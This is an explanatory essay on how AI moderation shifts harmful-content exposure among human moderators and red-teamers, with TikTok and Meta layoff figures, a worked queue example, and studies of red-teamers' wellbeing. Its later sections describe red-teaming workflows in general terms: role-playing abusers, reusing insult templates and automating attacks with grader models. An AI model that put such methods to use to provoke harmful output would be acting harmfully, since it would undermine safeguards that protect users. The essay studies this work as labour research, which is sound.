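Net Influencer reports that TikTok explained the 2026 Dublin cuts as a way to move resources from older frontline tasks to specialized jobs that need more judgment. But the tech workers' union in Dublin said in an open letter, quoted by Dan Israel, that the people at risk included those who write TikTok's rules, experts in local languages and markets, and specialists in child sexual abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. Those sound like the jobs TikTok said it wanted more of. The company may have meant to re-create some of them among the 320 new posts, but the letter makes it hard to accept that AI simply took over routine work.

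### Software, vendors and cheaper offices

TikTok uses AI for most of its removals. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection.

But part of the moderators' work went to other people. The Independent reports that TikTok reassigned the London roles to other European offices and outside providers. ByteDance denied that online safety had become a lower priority. The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that TikTok planned to move quality checks from Dublin to other regional hubs. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) says TikTok referred to "business partnerships", which could mean more outsourcing. Dan Israel describes TikTok and Meta as moving some of the work to lower-cost countries.

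TikTok already used vendors before these cuts. HR Grapevine's *'Monitored by AI all day'* (2026) reports that Lynda Ouazar, a former London moderator, spent part of her three years at TikTok checking the work of agency moderators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025) reports that low-paid employees of the vendor Telus Digital reviewed TikTok videos in Turkey and said the work harmed their mental health. By contrast, pay for the Dublin jobs started at about €45,000 a year, and the CWU called them better paid and more secure than the rest of the industry.

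If TikTok sends a video that a Dublin employee would have watched to a vendor's reviewer in a cheaper country, a person still has to watch it. TikTok saves money, and the reviewer probably has less protection than the employee did. TikTok has not published how many videos its vendors review, so only TikTok knows how much of the work went to vendors and how much went to AI.

Meta, by contrast, is cutting outsourced work instead of expanding it. According to heise, the first to lose their jobs are contract workers whose vendors do not get a new contract. RMIT reports that more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya were out of work after Meta ended a contract, and that cuts at a Dublin firm contracted for moderation and AI training affected 720 jobs. The annotators in Kenya had prepared data for AI systems, so people who help build AI are losing work as well as the people it replaces.

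Nobody has published a count of the moderators who lost work because of Meta's plan. The company cut about 8,000 of its own jobs in 2026, or 10 percent of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). That figure covers every kind of employee and excludes vendors' staff. Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* reports that Meta cut 20 percent of its workforce in Ireland. Meta's partners employed over 15,000 reviewers in January 2022, so more vendor jobs could be at risk than TikTok has announced cutting in all of Europe.

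### Retraining and new jobs

TikTok said it would offer other positions to some of the 667 Dublin staff at risk. The roughly 320 new posts could employ at most slightly under half of them, and only if no posts went to outsiders and the staff had the right skills. TikTok has not published how many moderators got one. The Irish Times reported that those who left were to receive a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service.

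TikTok cut jobs in Singapore on the same day in July, without saying how many. Some of the help for affected workers came from the Creative Media and Publishing Union, which offered its members career guidance and job matching, Net Influencer reports.

Meta moved about 7,000 employees to other jobs in 2026, many of them to new AI departments. It is unclear whether any had been moderators. Vendors' staff are not Meta employees, so they were presumably not among the 7,000, and there is no sign that Meta or its vendors retrained them. Meta says it still needs people to evaluate the AI's decisions, and a former reviewer might do this well. But Meta wants to do more of this work in-house, and a vendor's employee in another country would probably have little chance of being hired for it.

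### Exposure and health after the cuts

Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have published data on how much harmful material their remaining reviewers see or how those reviewers are doing. To find out whether reviewers are better off, the companies would have to compare the number of severe items each person sees in a week with the number before the change.

If TikTok's remaining EU moderators had to review as many severe videos as the larger workforce did in 2024, each would see 70 percent more of them. To keep each moderator's exposure at the 2024 level, AI or people outside that workforce would have had to take over about 41 percent of the severe videos. TikTok may well have achieved this, since AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

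Data on how much harmful content each moderator has reviewed probably exist. London moderators told The Independent that TikTok tracked their targets strictly, and a system that records which videos each person has reviewed could also count the ones labeled as torture or child abuse. Measuring moderators' health would take more effort. Either company could give them a short distress questionnaire every few months, ideally through an outside researcher so that people answer honestly, and repeat it with those it lays off.

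### Relief or loss

The former moderators who have spoken publicly mostly describe being replaced as a loss, although several also say the job harmed them.

Ouazar told Sky News, in an interview that Island FM also carried, that she enjoyed the job at first and found it rewarding. After TikTok moved her to some of the most extreme material on the platform, she had flashbacks, found it hard to sleep and lost motivation. She still told Elton that moderators "protect the public" from what the algorithms miss, and described them as TikTok's front line. She says she will never let her children use TikTok. She and four former colleagues are now suing the company over its treatment of staff.

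Other moderators in London called their work stressful and complained that TikTok pitted them against one another. After TikTok told them it was cutting their jobs, they asked an employment tribunal for reinstatement as well as compensation. Asking for reinstatement is partly a legal tactic, so it does not prove that all of them wanted to return. But they had also been organizing a union to improve those conditions, which suggests that they wanted the job improved more than they wanted it to end.

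These views come from people who are suing or campaigning, and moderators who were glad to leave have less reason to call a journalist. A survey of everyone who lost a job in these rounds of layoffs would give a fairer picture, particularly if it separated people who had reviewed severe material every day from those who had not. The daily reviewers have the most to gain from never seeing such material again, but whether losing the job left them better off probably still depends on whether they found another one, as it did for the former moderators in Africa.

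## Which items people still have to look at

TikTok told Singapore's media regulator that software reviews every video first and that moderators then add context the software may miss. An item can still reach a person if the software is unsure about it, a user complains, it may have to go to the police, or the company is checking its system. Whether automation makes the remaining workers' days better or worse depends on which items they still have to review. Someone who handles appeals may spend the day on paintings of nudes, while a colleague who prepares police reports sees mostly child abuse.

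### Uncertain items and user reports

People still review the items with middling scores, as they did with the older classifiers. For example, YouTube and Spotify hold ambiguous comments for a person to review, according to *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of how to protect moderators from hate speech.

The platform chooses how wide that middle band is. People review far more items if the software needs a confidence score of 99 percent to act alone than if it needs only 80 percent. A platform can therefore raise its automation rate without improving the software, by accepting more mistakes. The method also catches mistakes only when their confidence scores are low, because items with high scores never enter the review queue.

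User reports go to the same human review as the software's flags, according to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Items often wait for review because services have too few moderators for the volume. For some kinds of content, user reports may be sending fewer items to review, because people cannot report a video that was removed before anyone watched it. In a letter to a committee of British MPs, TikTok (2026) said that 93 percent of the misinformation videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025 had no views, up from 80.1 percent a year earlier.

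### Appeals and police reports

People decide appeals on TikTok, according to the company's page *Content moderation*. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so platforms there cannot leave these decisions entirely to software.

Appeals can create a lot of work for human reviewers. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos equal 4.8 percent of the removals, though some may have been removed in an earlier quarter. If a person watched each reinstated video once, that took 8.4 million human views, not counting failed appeals.

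Most of the reinstated videos were probably mild, since TikTok concluded that they could stay up. The social network Bluesky offers a similar example. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used the delay between a post and its label to estimate whether software or a person had applied the label. One label that seemed suited to software was slow to appear. Bluesky explained in its moderation report that it mostly applied this label to posts whose authors had appealed after software misclassified figurative art. But people who post videos of killings can appeal too, and a moderator may have to watch the video to reject the appeal.

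Reports to the police involve few items, nearly all of them severe. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. When a file's fingerprint matches a known image, software can send a report without anyone looking at the file. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the police had needed a warrant to open images Google had reported, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other American courts have ruled differently. Where the ruling applies, a platform that wants the police to act quickly has a reason to make an employee look at the images first.

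### Audits, golden sets and new kinds of harm

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. People presumably checked a sample to get this figure. If the same rate held in the first half of 2026, more than two million of TikTok's automated removals in the EU were mistakes, which helps explain why appeals still take people so much work.

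A random audit sample is a fair way to measure the overall error rate, but it reveals little about rare kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early text classifier. Only 0.017 percent of the user prompts sampled contained hateful threats, so an auditor who read 10,000 random prompts would expect to find about two. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labeled as harmful and ten that the model rated as more likely harmful than not. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it exposes auditors to much more disturbing material than a random sample would.

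Golden sets also require experts to read harmful items. The sets go out of date when the rules or users' slang change, and slang can change quickly. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission by a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption pairs the number six million with a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Someone usually has to work out such a code before a company can write a rule about it.

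A model can write the first examples of a new kind of harm, as OpenAI's did for self-harm. Synthetic text reduced the need to search real users' prompts, but when a category was still short of examples later on, Markov and colleagues sent the generated texts out for labeling and had people inspect them.

### Human and AI labels for hate speech on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels on German TikTok comments. The researchers collected 277,902 comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a model to pick out the 25,974 that discussed immigration. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of these as hostile to immigrants or not. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 labeled the whole set.

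Hostility toward immigrants was hard to distinguish from criticism of immigration policy, so the researchers asked both people and models two separate questions. The first was whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second was whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

The researchers then trained small classifiers on the labels and tested them on comments that several crowdworkers had judged. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 for hostile comments and another for all other comments, then averages the two. They repeated the experiment with four base models.

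| Training labels | Cost | Macro-F1 across the four base models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.725 to 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.724 to 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 to 0.771 |

Three of the four base models did better when trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels than on the human labels, and the fourth did worse. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were nearly equal for three of the four. GPT-5.2's advantage therefore came mostly from the number of labels rather than from better judgment. A GPT-5.2 label costs about a tenth of a cent, compared with eight cents for one from a crowdworker, so a company can afford many more of them.

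All of these classifiers still got roughly one test comment in five or six wrong, and those trained on AI labels were more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14 percent of their mistakes with confidence above 90 percent, compared with 11 to 30 percent for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 percent for those trained on Qwen3.5's. If a platform sent every comment below 90 percent confidence to a person, moderators would see at least 86 percent of the mistakes made by a classifier trained on human labels, but perhaps only 61 percent of those made by one trained on Qwen3.5's. Using cheaper labels could therefore shorten the review queue but leave more mistakes unreviewed.

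The models' errors were concentrated in certain subjects. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control "hostile" more often than the crowdworkers did, by 49 percentage points. Hakimi and colleagues think that words about borders, combined with a negative tone, triggered the label whatever the commenter's view was. On comments about welfare, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.7 points above the human rate when the researchers asked it a single overall question, but the two-question format reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

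Some of these mistakes are differences of opinion. On the most contested subjects, any two crowdworkers agreed only 56 to 69 percent of the time. Their pay was based on three hours for the main round, or about ten seconds per comment, which is not much time for a subtle one. An expert who relabeled 120 comments agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88.3 percent of them. Neither the crowdworkers nor the models saw the video that a comment responded to, so both may have misread comments that were clear in context.

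Classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels both failed on ironic comments. One comment quoted a line about taking people as they are, then added a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term for a dominant national culture to which immigrants are expected to adapt. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or *Leitkultur*. All the classifiers gave the same wrong answer, with average confidence between 88 and 94 percent.

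Crowdworkers in the study made about 4,350 judgments for the golden set, because three or six of them judged each of its 1,200 comments, and 3,800 for training. Using only AI labels for training would have cut their reading by a little under half. The reduction would be proportionally larger in a bigger project, since a golden set need not grow as fast as the training data.

### Context, identity and language

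Models can also misjudge a post's purpose. The British charity Full Fact reports in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* that TikTok penalized a video it had made to teach people about misinformation. Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes, but outsiders cannot confirm this. In *TikTok boss defends AI content moderation*, Jacobs reports that TikTok's Ali Law says newer models can tell a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent video. They may well be able to, but recognizing that someone is repeating a false claim in order to correct it is harder than recognizing a kitchen.

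There is less evidence on reclaimed slurs. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues held a workshop for 16 queer people who work in AI. The four who discussed content moderation worried that classifiers flag queer bodies regardless of context and so remove posts by drag performers and transgender creators. They discussed a hypothetical system for removing sexual images, so the workshop produced no error rate, and it did not test slurs.

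Markov and colleagues found a related problem in an early version of OpenAI's classifier, which rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They added 69,000 artificial examples to teach it that a group's name alone is not an insult. Its average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but some of the bias remained. Current models handle context much better, so they may no longer make this mistake.

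Only about 5 percent of the texts used to train that classifier were not in English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it in other languages. The Meta employees' complaints reported by Dupré do not show how often errors occur outside English. A study of German also cannot show how well a model labels Amharic or Tigrinya, which have far less text to learn from. If AI is less reliable in those languages, their speakers will probably have to review a larger share of posts, including severe ones that software would decide if they were in English.

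### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000,000 items, of which 50,000 are severe. If 1,000 workers each view 1,000 items, each sees 50 severe ones on average. A worker could view that many items in a single busy day. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that TikTok moderators in Berlin reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, according to their union.

The platform then introduces an AI system, which decides 900,000 items and escalates the other 100,000 to people. The escalated items include 30,000 severe ones, and the AI decides the remaining 20,000 severe items. People also audit a random 1 percent of the AI's decisions, which adds 9,000 items, about 200 of them severe.

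People now view 109,000 items, 89 percent fewer than before. These include 30,200 severe items, a fall of about 40 percent. If each worker still views 1,000 items, the platform needs 109 workers, and the other 891 see none. Each of the 109 sees about 277 severe items, more than five times as many as before.

As long as each worker's quota stays the same, exposure per worker depends only on the severe share of the items people view:

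severe items per worker = items per worker × (severe items people view / all items people view)

The next table varies the severe share of the escalated items and keeps everything else the same.

| Severe share of escalated items | Severe items people view | Change from 50,000 | Severe items per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | None | 459 |
| 30% | 30,200 | −40% | 277 |
| 10% | 10,400 | −79% | 95 |
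| 5% | 5,450 | −89% | 50 |
| 2% | 2,480 | −95% | 23 |

The break-even point is 5 percent, the share of the original items that were severe. Above it, each remaining worker is worse off than before, even though people as a whole view fewer severe items. Below it, each remaining worker also views fewer severe items.

The number of severe items each worker sees depends as much on staffing as on the AI. If 30 percent of escalated items are severe, the platform could bring each worker back to 50 severe items by keeping 604 workers instead of 109, but it would lose most of the savings. Harder cases also take longer to review. If each item took twice as long, the platform would need 218 workers, and each would see about 139 severe items in the same number of hours.

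The choice of audit sample also affects how many severe items each worker sees. If the platform followed OpenAI's approach and made half of the 9,000 audited items severe, each of the 109 workers would see about 317 severe items instead of 277. The example leaves out appeals and police reports, which would also change the mix.

### What is known about the remaining queues

No platform appears to have published a breakdown of the items in a live human review queue. The BBC reported in August 2025 that TikTok says its investment in automation is reducing how often reviewers see distressing footage. This could mean fewer viewings in total or fewer per reviewer. In the worked example, the total falls but the number per reviewer rises.

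Markov and colleagues measured how much harmful content was in something close to a queue, the text that annotators labeled to train OpenAI's classifier. When OpenAI picked user prompts at random, 3.4 percent were harmful. When a model helped choose them, about 40 percent were. The share with extremely graphic violence rose from 0.25 to 4.27 percent, and the share with sexual content involving minors rose from 0.24 to 2.42 percent. An annotator who read 1,000 prompts chosen with the model's help would expect to find about 43 with extremely graphic violence, compared with two or three in 1,000 random prompts.

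Those figures probably overstate the share of harmful content in a live moderation queue. OpenAI wanted harmful examples for training, so it included prompts with high scores as well as uncertain ones. A platform would normally handle the high-scoring items automatically. The figures do apply to annotators, who may see a higher share of harmful text as the selection model improves.

People were involved in about six million of TikTok's content removals in the EU in the first half of 2026. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, 64 more than in the previous half-year (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If the removals were spread evenly among them over about 125 working days, each moderator dealt with roughly 13 a day. Most of the removed content was probably not severe, since TikTok's main reasons for removing content in the EU in late 2025 were regulated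 goods and sensitive or mature themes, according to Social Media Today.

Thirteen removals a day is far fewer than the 277 severe items in the worked example. But the estimate leaves out graphic videos that moderators watched and left up, and any automated removals they checked in audits. It is also an average, so if TikTok sends most severe videos to a specialist team, that team could see far more than the average while most moderators rarely see anything disturbing.

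### Whether the remaining items are worse or milder

Reviewing severe content is often easiest to automate when the content is clear-cut. Software can recognize known child abuse images from their digital fingerprints, and a model needs little cultural knowledge to identify a beheading. In 2021, TikTok began letting software remove nudity, violence and graphic content in the US and Canada without human review. Kastrenakes reported for The Verge that TikTok did this partly to limit the distressing videos moderators had to watch. Bluesky also uses automated tools for sexual and graphic content, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. If software handles the clear-cut severe content, people are left with items such as sarcasm, disputed art and arguments about border control, which may be tedious or unpleasant but are much less likely to distress them.

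This argument is strongest for disputes about speech. It is weaker for violence, because an item can be obviously horrible and still hard to judge. With a video of an execution, a moderator may have to decide whether the person who posted it is a journalist, a grieving relative or a supporter of the killers, which usually requires watching at least part of the video.

Sending uncertain items to people can also raise the share of severe material in their queue. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 videos a 40 percent chance of showing torture, about 40 of them will show it. That is a much higher share than among ordinary uploads, where it is close to zero, even though the model has already removed the clearest cases. The effect depends on what the model is unsure about, and a queue of comments that might be sarcastic will contain hardly any severe material.

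The overall effect depends on how much of each kind a platform chooses to leave to people. It could let software remove violent videos at a lower confidence threshold and keep people for disputes about speech. That would probably bring most platforms below the break-even point, but it would also remove more news footage and evidence of war crimes. A journalist whose film of an air strike is removed is likely to appeal, and a moderator will then have to watch it.

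## People who test AI systems by provoking harmful output

Unlike moderators, who judge material that already exists, red-teamers have to get an AI system to produce harmful material so that developers can fix the weakness before a user finds it. Software can remove a beheading video before any moderator sees it, but a company can't shield red-teamers from harmful output in the same way because their job is to find it.

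*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the work into steps. The red-teamer takes on the role of someone who might misuse the system, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, plans what that person would try, and then judges the output. The role can also be that of an innocent user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Preparing for a role can itself be unpleasant. One red-teamer interviewed for *AURA*, a study of people who work with harmful content (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors use language.

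Unlike moderators, for whom a day without harmful content is a good one, red-teamers may have failed at their job if they see none. Their pay sometimes depends on success, as it did for one former worker on Outlier.

Employers don't always welcome red-teamers' success. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or are closely involved in it. One said his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. Another's team gained access to the inner workings of a weather prediction system, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Such reactions could affect red-teamers' health as well as users' safety. In the 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators' distress seemed to depend partly on feedback about how their work helped users. Red-teamers whose findings annoy their managers probably get little such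 feedback.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early study that is still unusually open about who did the work and what they earned. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's chatbots. These attacks later supplied hostile prompts for Constitutional AI.

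For each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan, then talked with the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the chatbot gave two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one, so a four-turn conversation meant reading eight responses. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They considered about 35 percent of their attacks successful.

Anthropic recruited 307 of the 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. The other 17 came from the freelance platform Upwork and earned $20 an hour. In some of the same months, Sama's junior labelers in Nairobi took home less than a tenth as much an hour.

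Paying workers by the set encouraged shortcuts. Some found a template that produced insults and reused it with small changes. Ganguli and colleagues regard the results as low-quality data, but the shortcut may have been easier on the workers than inventing something new and cruel each time.

Most of the workers did very little red-teaming. About 50 of them made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, or about 620 conversations each. At ten conversations an hour, that is about 60 hours of work spread over up to eight months. A full-time moderator could spend that long on harmful content in less than a month.

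Workers also chose their own topics, and Anthropic told them to stay within what they could tolerate. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common subjects in a sample of 1,000 attacks, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common.

### Who answered the wellbeing survey

Ganguli and colleagues write that the red team enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. They mention surveys and informal feedback, but the only wellbeing figures they published come from people who reviewed the attacks rather than carrying them out. Anthropic asked a group of Upwork workers to read the 1,000 sampled conversations and judge how well each attack had succeeded. A pool of 15 of these reviewers returned 49 optional surveys about how the task had made them feel.

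The reviewers seem to have been calm and moderately interested, on average. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), "upset" averaged 0.31, and "hostile", "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" all averaged lower. The highest average was 1.73, for "attentive", and "inspired" averaged 0.92. One reviewer wrote, "These tasks are so fun".

Fifteen people are too few to rule out an uncommon harm, and anyone who hated the task could ignore the survey or leave. Anthropic also sent the survey soon after people finished a batch of conversations, so it could not detect nightmares or intrusive images that came weeks later. The reviewers had not invented the scenarios or played the abuser, the parts of red-teaming that worry researchers most. The survey is mildly reassuring about reading harmful text under good conditions, but it provides almost no evidence about the 324 attackers.

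### Why other red-teamers may fare worse

Anthropic's reviewers had no quota, could preview a conversation and skip it, and could talk to the researchers and one another in a shared chat. The attackers worked only with text and could stop at any time. Most of these conditions may not hold elsewhere.

Letting workers choose their topics makes thorough testing difficult. If they can avoid child exploitation, most will, and the developer will learn little about one of the worst things its system might do, so someone eventually has to take the assignment. Ren and colleagues interviewed an outside expert on a government chatbot in China who received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The expert did not choose the terms, though many may have been political rather than disturbing.

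Ren and colleagues found that the mental toll was particularly acute for people who worked with images and video, which seem to be harder to bear than text. One woman who tested systems for an online retailer said that a male colleague had resigned and told her that looking at AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. Some of the moderators interviewed by Spence and Bifulco had similar problems. The woman said her managers gradually moved men off this work and women onto it, because they considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, and only two of the people interviewed were women. But it suggests that an employer that learns a task is harmful may look for people who will put up with it.

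The hours can also be much longer than in Anthropic's study. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 moderators, data labelers and red-teamers in the summer of 2023. The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while 61 percent of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Across the sample, people who worked with the content for longer stretches slept worse (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation doesn't prove that the longer stretches caused the worse sleep, but if more people red-team full-time, their sleep may suffer too.

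Red-teamers who work for vendors may also get less help. One told Zhang and colleagues that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Most companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support, even to red-teamers on their own staff. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies increasingly shifting red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas. An overseas worker who needs the income and has a target to meet can't stop as easily as an American crowdworker who can close the browser tab.

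### Measured harm and expected harm

Many researchers expect red-teamers to suffer moral injury, the distress of doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. Moderators can suffer it too, but red-teamers actively help produce the harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people got at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this".

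These findings come mainly from interviews with 22 people, seven of whom did red-teaming. When Zhang and colleagues later showed 14 workers a list of 11 challenges drawn from the first stage of the research, moral injury was among the three they were least inclined to recognize. Only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI, so this is weak evidence against the interview findings, but it suggests that moral injury may be uncommon among people who mostly moderate or label.

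Zhang and colleagues report the survey's other health figures only for all 67 workers, not separately for the nine red-teamers, a group too small for averages to mean much. On average, the 67 workers rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

Everyone surveyed had access to therapy or other professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it, compared with 72 percent of the whole sample. The others may not have needed it, and one did not feel affected enough to go. But there may be other reasons. At a 2023 hacking conference where over 2,000 volunteers tested chatbots, nobody used the on-call therapists. The organizers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues object that people may have stayed away for other reasons, such as stigma.

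In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues make the fullest case that red-teaming is dangerous to mental health, largely by analogy. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. So taking part in something distressing may do more harm than just seeing it.

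Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be stressful even though it hurts nobody else. They point to an experiment in which participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. Participants knew she was not real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

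This is the closest of the analogies, and it makes short-term distress among red-teamers quite plausible. It does not show that the distress lasts. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to write a racist essay also usually has no victim in front of them, as the participants did. Red-teamers have a good reason for what they do, which may protect them. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees compared red teams to security guards for AI.

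Pendse and colleagues overstate the direct evidence. They write that red-teamers report impaired sleep, nightmares and PTSD symptoms, citing press articles and a study by Zhang and colleagues. But the study did not measure PTSD, and its figures for sleep and nightmares combined moderators, labelers and red-teamers. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had tested AI systems, give better first-hand testimony. They wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll".

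Nobody seems to have given a sizable group of red-teamers the standard questionnaires that researchers use with moderators. Some red-teamers are probably harmed, particularly those who work with images or are assigned severe topics, but any percentage would be a guess until someone does such a survey.

### AI-generated abuse at xAI

Some people come across severe AI-generated material without trying to provoke it. Elon Musk's company xAI has hundreds of "AI tutors" who label responses from its chatbot, Grok, to improve them. Grok has a "sexy" mode and an image generator with a "spicy" setting, so users ask for a lot of sexual material, and the tutors see some of the results.

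In September 2025, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some xAI workers had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 of them had dealt with sexually explicit material, including users' requests for child abuse content, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Tangermann writes in *Grok's Populi* that the 12 encountered explicit material regularly. The summaries do not make clear how many of the 12 saw abuse images and how many saw only the requests.

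The Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) describes a waiver that xAI sent its tutors in spring 2025. The waiver warned that the work would expose them to violent and sexual content that might be "disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". Over the next few months, some tutors listened to users' sexual conversations with Grok, including some held in Teslas. A worker on Grok's audio recognition said that the training material sometimes depicted sexual violence. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

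xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. This rule happened to protect the workers as well. By summer 2025 it had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-generated nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone in a photo and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

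The product decision therefore changed what workers had to look at. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line against unpleasant content has more gray areas to deal with. Someone has to judge them, and at xAI this could mean deciding whether a sexualized figure looked like an adult.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that file matching does not recognize an image that AI has just edited, so it offers little protection from this material. The first person to see such an image may be a worker who was only supposed to rate its quality. Musk has said he is not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok.

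Siddiqui and colleagues describe the tutors as employees. Workers at vendors also rate chatbot output, and some of them presumably see similar content, but nobody appears to have counted how many.

### What automated red-teaming has replaced

AI models can now make many of the attempts to provoke harmful output, as they did in the tests of GPT-6 Astra. If another model grades the responses, nobody has to read the failed attempts.

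Automation is most useful for producing many versions of a harm that people already know about. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a system but could find only a little online. He had ChatGPT rewrite each human-written piece in many ways, and his whole team adopted the method. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early automated method that also began with human work, about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots.

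In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called the tools inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. That finding is already dated, because models have improved a lot and large companies now routinely use them to red-team. Smaller teams may not do so yet.

People are still useful for noticing new kinds of harm. Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that appeared in none of the crowdworkers' 38,961 conversations. A current model might well generate those attacks too, but when it produces something unfamiliar, a person may have to decide whether it is harmful and to whom.

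Cultural knowledge is harder to hand over to AI, and relying on people for it can put the burden on those whom the content targets. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team of only white men should not test a feature alone. The red-teamer also worried about the long-term effect on colleagues who repeatedly see offensive material about their own group. If AI takes over the generic tests, tests that need cultural knowledge could make up a larger share of the work left for people.

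Someone also has to confirm whether each attack worked. In Anthropic's study, the attacker and three reviewers often disagreed about this. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no and left out the attacker's own, agreement rose only to 0.55. A grader model cannot reliably match human judgment when people disagree this much, so a careful company will have people check at least some of the model's grades.

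The people who check AI-generated attacks may see a higher share of harmful output than the old red-teamers did. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts and a grader sends the checkers the 1,000 that seem to have worked. If the grader is accurate, nearly all of those will be harmful, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers thought about two-thirds of their attacks had failed. But the checkers don't have to invent attacks or play a role. Their job is much like a moderator's, so the risk of moral injury should fall even if the risk from exposure does not.

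### Hours saved

No AI company appears to have published how many hours of human red-teaming automation has saved. Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of how many hours there were to save. At ten or more conversations an hour, its 38,961 attacks took at most 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Automating all of it would have spared people far less exposure than automating a small part of the moderation at Meta or TikTok. Red-teaming has grown a great deal since then, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

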